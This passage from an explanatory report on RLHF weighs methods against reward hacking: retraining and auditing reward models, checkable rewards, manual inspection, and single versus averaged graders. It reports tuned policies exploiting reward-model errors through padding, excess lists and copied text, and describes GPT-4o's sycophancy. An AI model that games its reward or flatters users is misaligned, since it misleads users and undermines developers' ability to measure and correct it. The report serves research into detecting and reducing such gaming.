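Developers can instead retrain the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this without new labels by giving more weight to the existing training answers that the current policy is more likely to write. It reports significantly better results on summarisation and chat. Retraining in this way reduces errors caused by unfamiliar answers, but it would not fix a preference for padding that comes from the labels themselves.

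Checkable rewards avoid learned graders, and they work best where an answer key or a program can determine whether an answer is right. They help little with tone or flattery. The experiment by Yuan and colleagues shows that even a correct answer key can lose its influence when a developer combines it with easier targets.

Reading the policy's answers is slow, but it can reveal problems that nobody has designed a test for. Eisenstein and colleagues found the excess lists and copied passages by inspecting answers, then counted them automatically. Once someone has noticed such a feature, tracking its frequency through training takes almost no effort. People can also miss problems, as the users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o and liked it did. Reviewers therefore need to look at many answers together and consider more than whether each one is pleasant to read.

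Developers can audit the reward model before any training, and doing so costs less than a tuning run. They should report bias separately for each category, because Ghazaryan and Dönmez found totals near zero where opposite biases had cancelled out. A good audit result does not guarantee that the tuned model will be unbiased.

### The case for one well-audited reward model

A single reward model is cheaper to run than several, and the savings can pay for a larger model or better preference data. In experiments by Ivison, Hou, Wang and their colleagues, larger reward models usually improved performance in mathematics and reasoning. If a developer's candidate reward models share most of their errors, using five instead of one adds little.

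A single reward model is also easier to debug. When a tuned model starts to overuse lists, the developer can test the reward model on matched pairs, find the preference and correct the training data. If the reward is an average of five models, the overuse could come from all five or from a strong preference in one. Removing a bonus of 0.5 points from one model lowers the average bonus by only 0.1. When a reward combines weighted signals, the weights may also be wrong, even if every signal is sound.

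Kohli's results give this case some support. The best of the nine judges roughly matched the full panel on one dataset (71.8% against 72.0%) and beat it on two others (84.2% against 77.7%, and 91.2% against 88.7%). More sophisticated voting rules did not close the gap between the panel and what independent judges would have achieved. But Kohli identified the best judge by its accuracy on the same items, whereas a developer would first need labelled examples to find it. The judges also voted on fixed questions, so no policy was learning to exploit their mistakes.

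The evidence favours ensembles when a process searches for a reward model's mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues saw the most overoptimization with single reward models. In Afrin and Shihab's test, selecting answers with the grader that had done best on separate data gave a correct answer for 9 of the 120 problems, compared with 12 for the plain mean of the graders' scores. That difference could be chance, but the single grader also overrated the selected answers significantly more. Averaging also reduces individual models' errors that an audit would miss because nobody thought to test for them.

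A developer with two good reward models can average them for training or keep one out to check the policy. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them cuts the error variance of the training reward by a quarter. Keeping one out provides an outside score that can show when to stop training, which a reward model can no longer provide once it has helped train the policy.
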